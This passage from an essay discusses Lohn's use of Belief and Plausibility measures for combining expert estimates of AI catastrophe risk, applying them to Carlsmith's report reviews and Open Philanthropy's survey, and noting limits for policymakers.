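The result of combining experts' judgements also depends on how much of their uncertainty is ignorance. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each judgement is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Carlsmith's reviewers weren't independent in this sense, because they had all read the same report. For experts who assess the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds when nobody claims any ignorance. He admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that people have had less practice at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probabilities.

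His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these formulas. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. Those questions would have been useful in Open Philanthropy's survey. Thorstad's criticisms of instrumental convergence, for example, are a reason for low Belief in Alignment Difficulty, but his 0.1% also requires strong evidence *against* that premise. If the survey had asked for that evidence separately, readers could have seen whether he had any.

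Plausibility can mislead in the other direction. Anything that nobody has studied is highly plausible in Lohn's sense, because no evidence counts against it. He thinks high plausibility figures for AI might prompt governments to act more aggressively, but so might high figures for many other poorly understood dangers. A government with a limited budget still has to decide which of these dangers are more likely.
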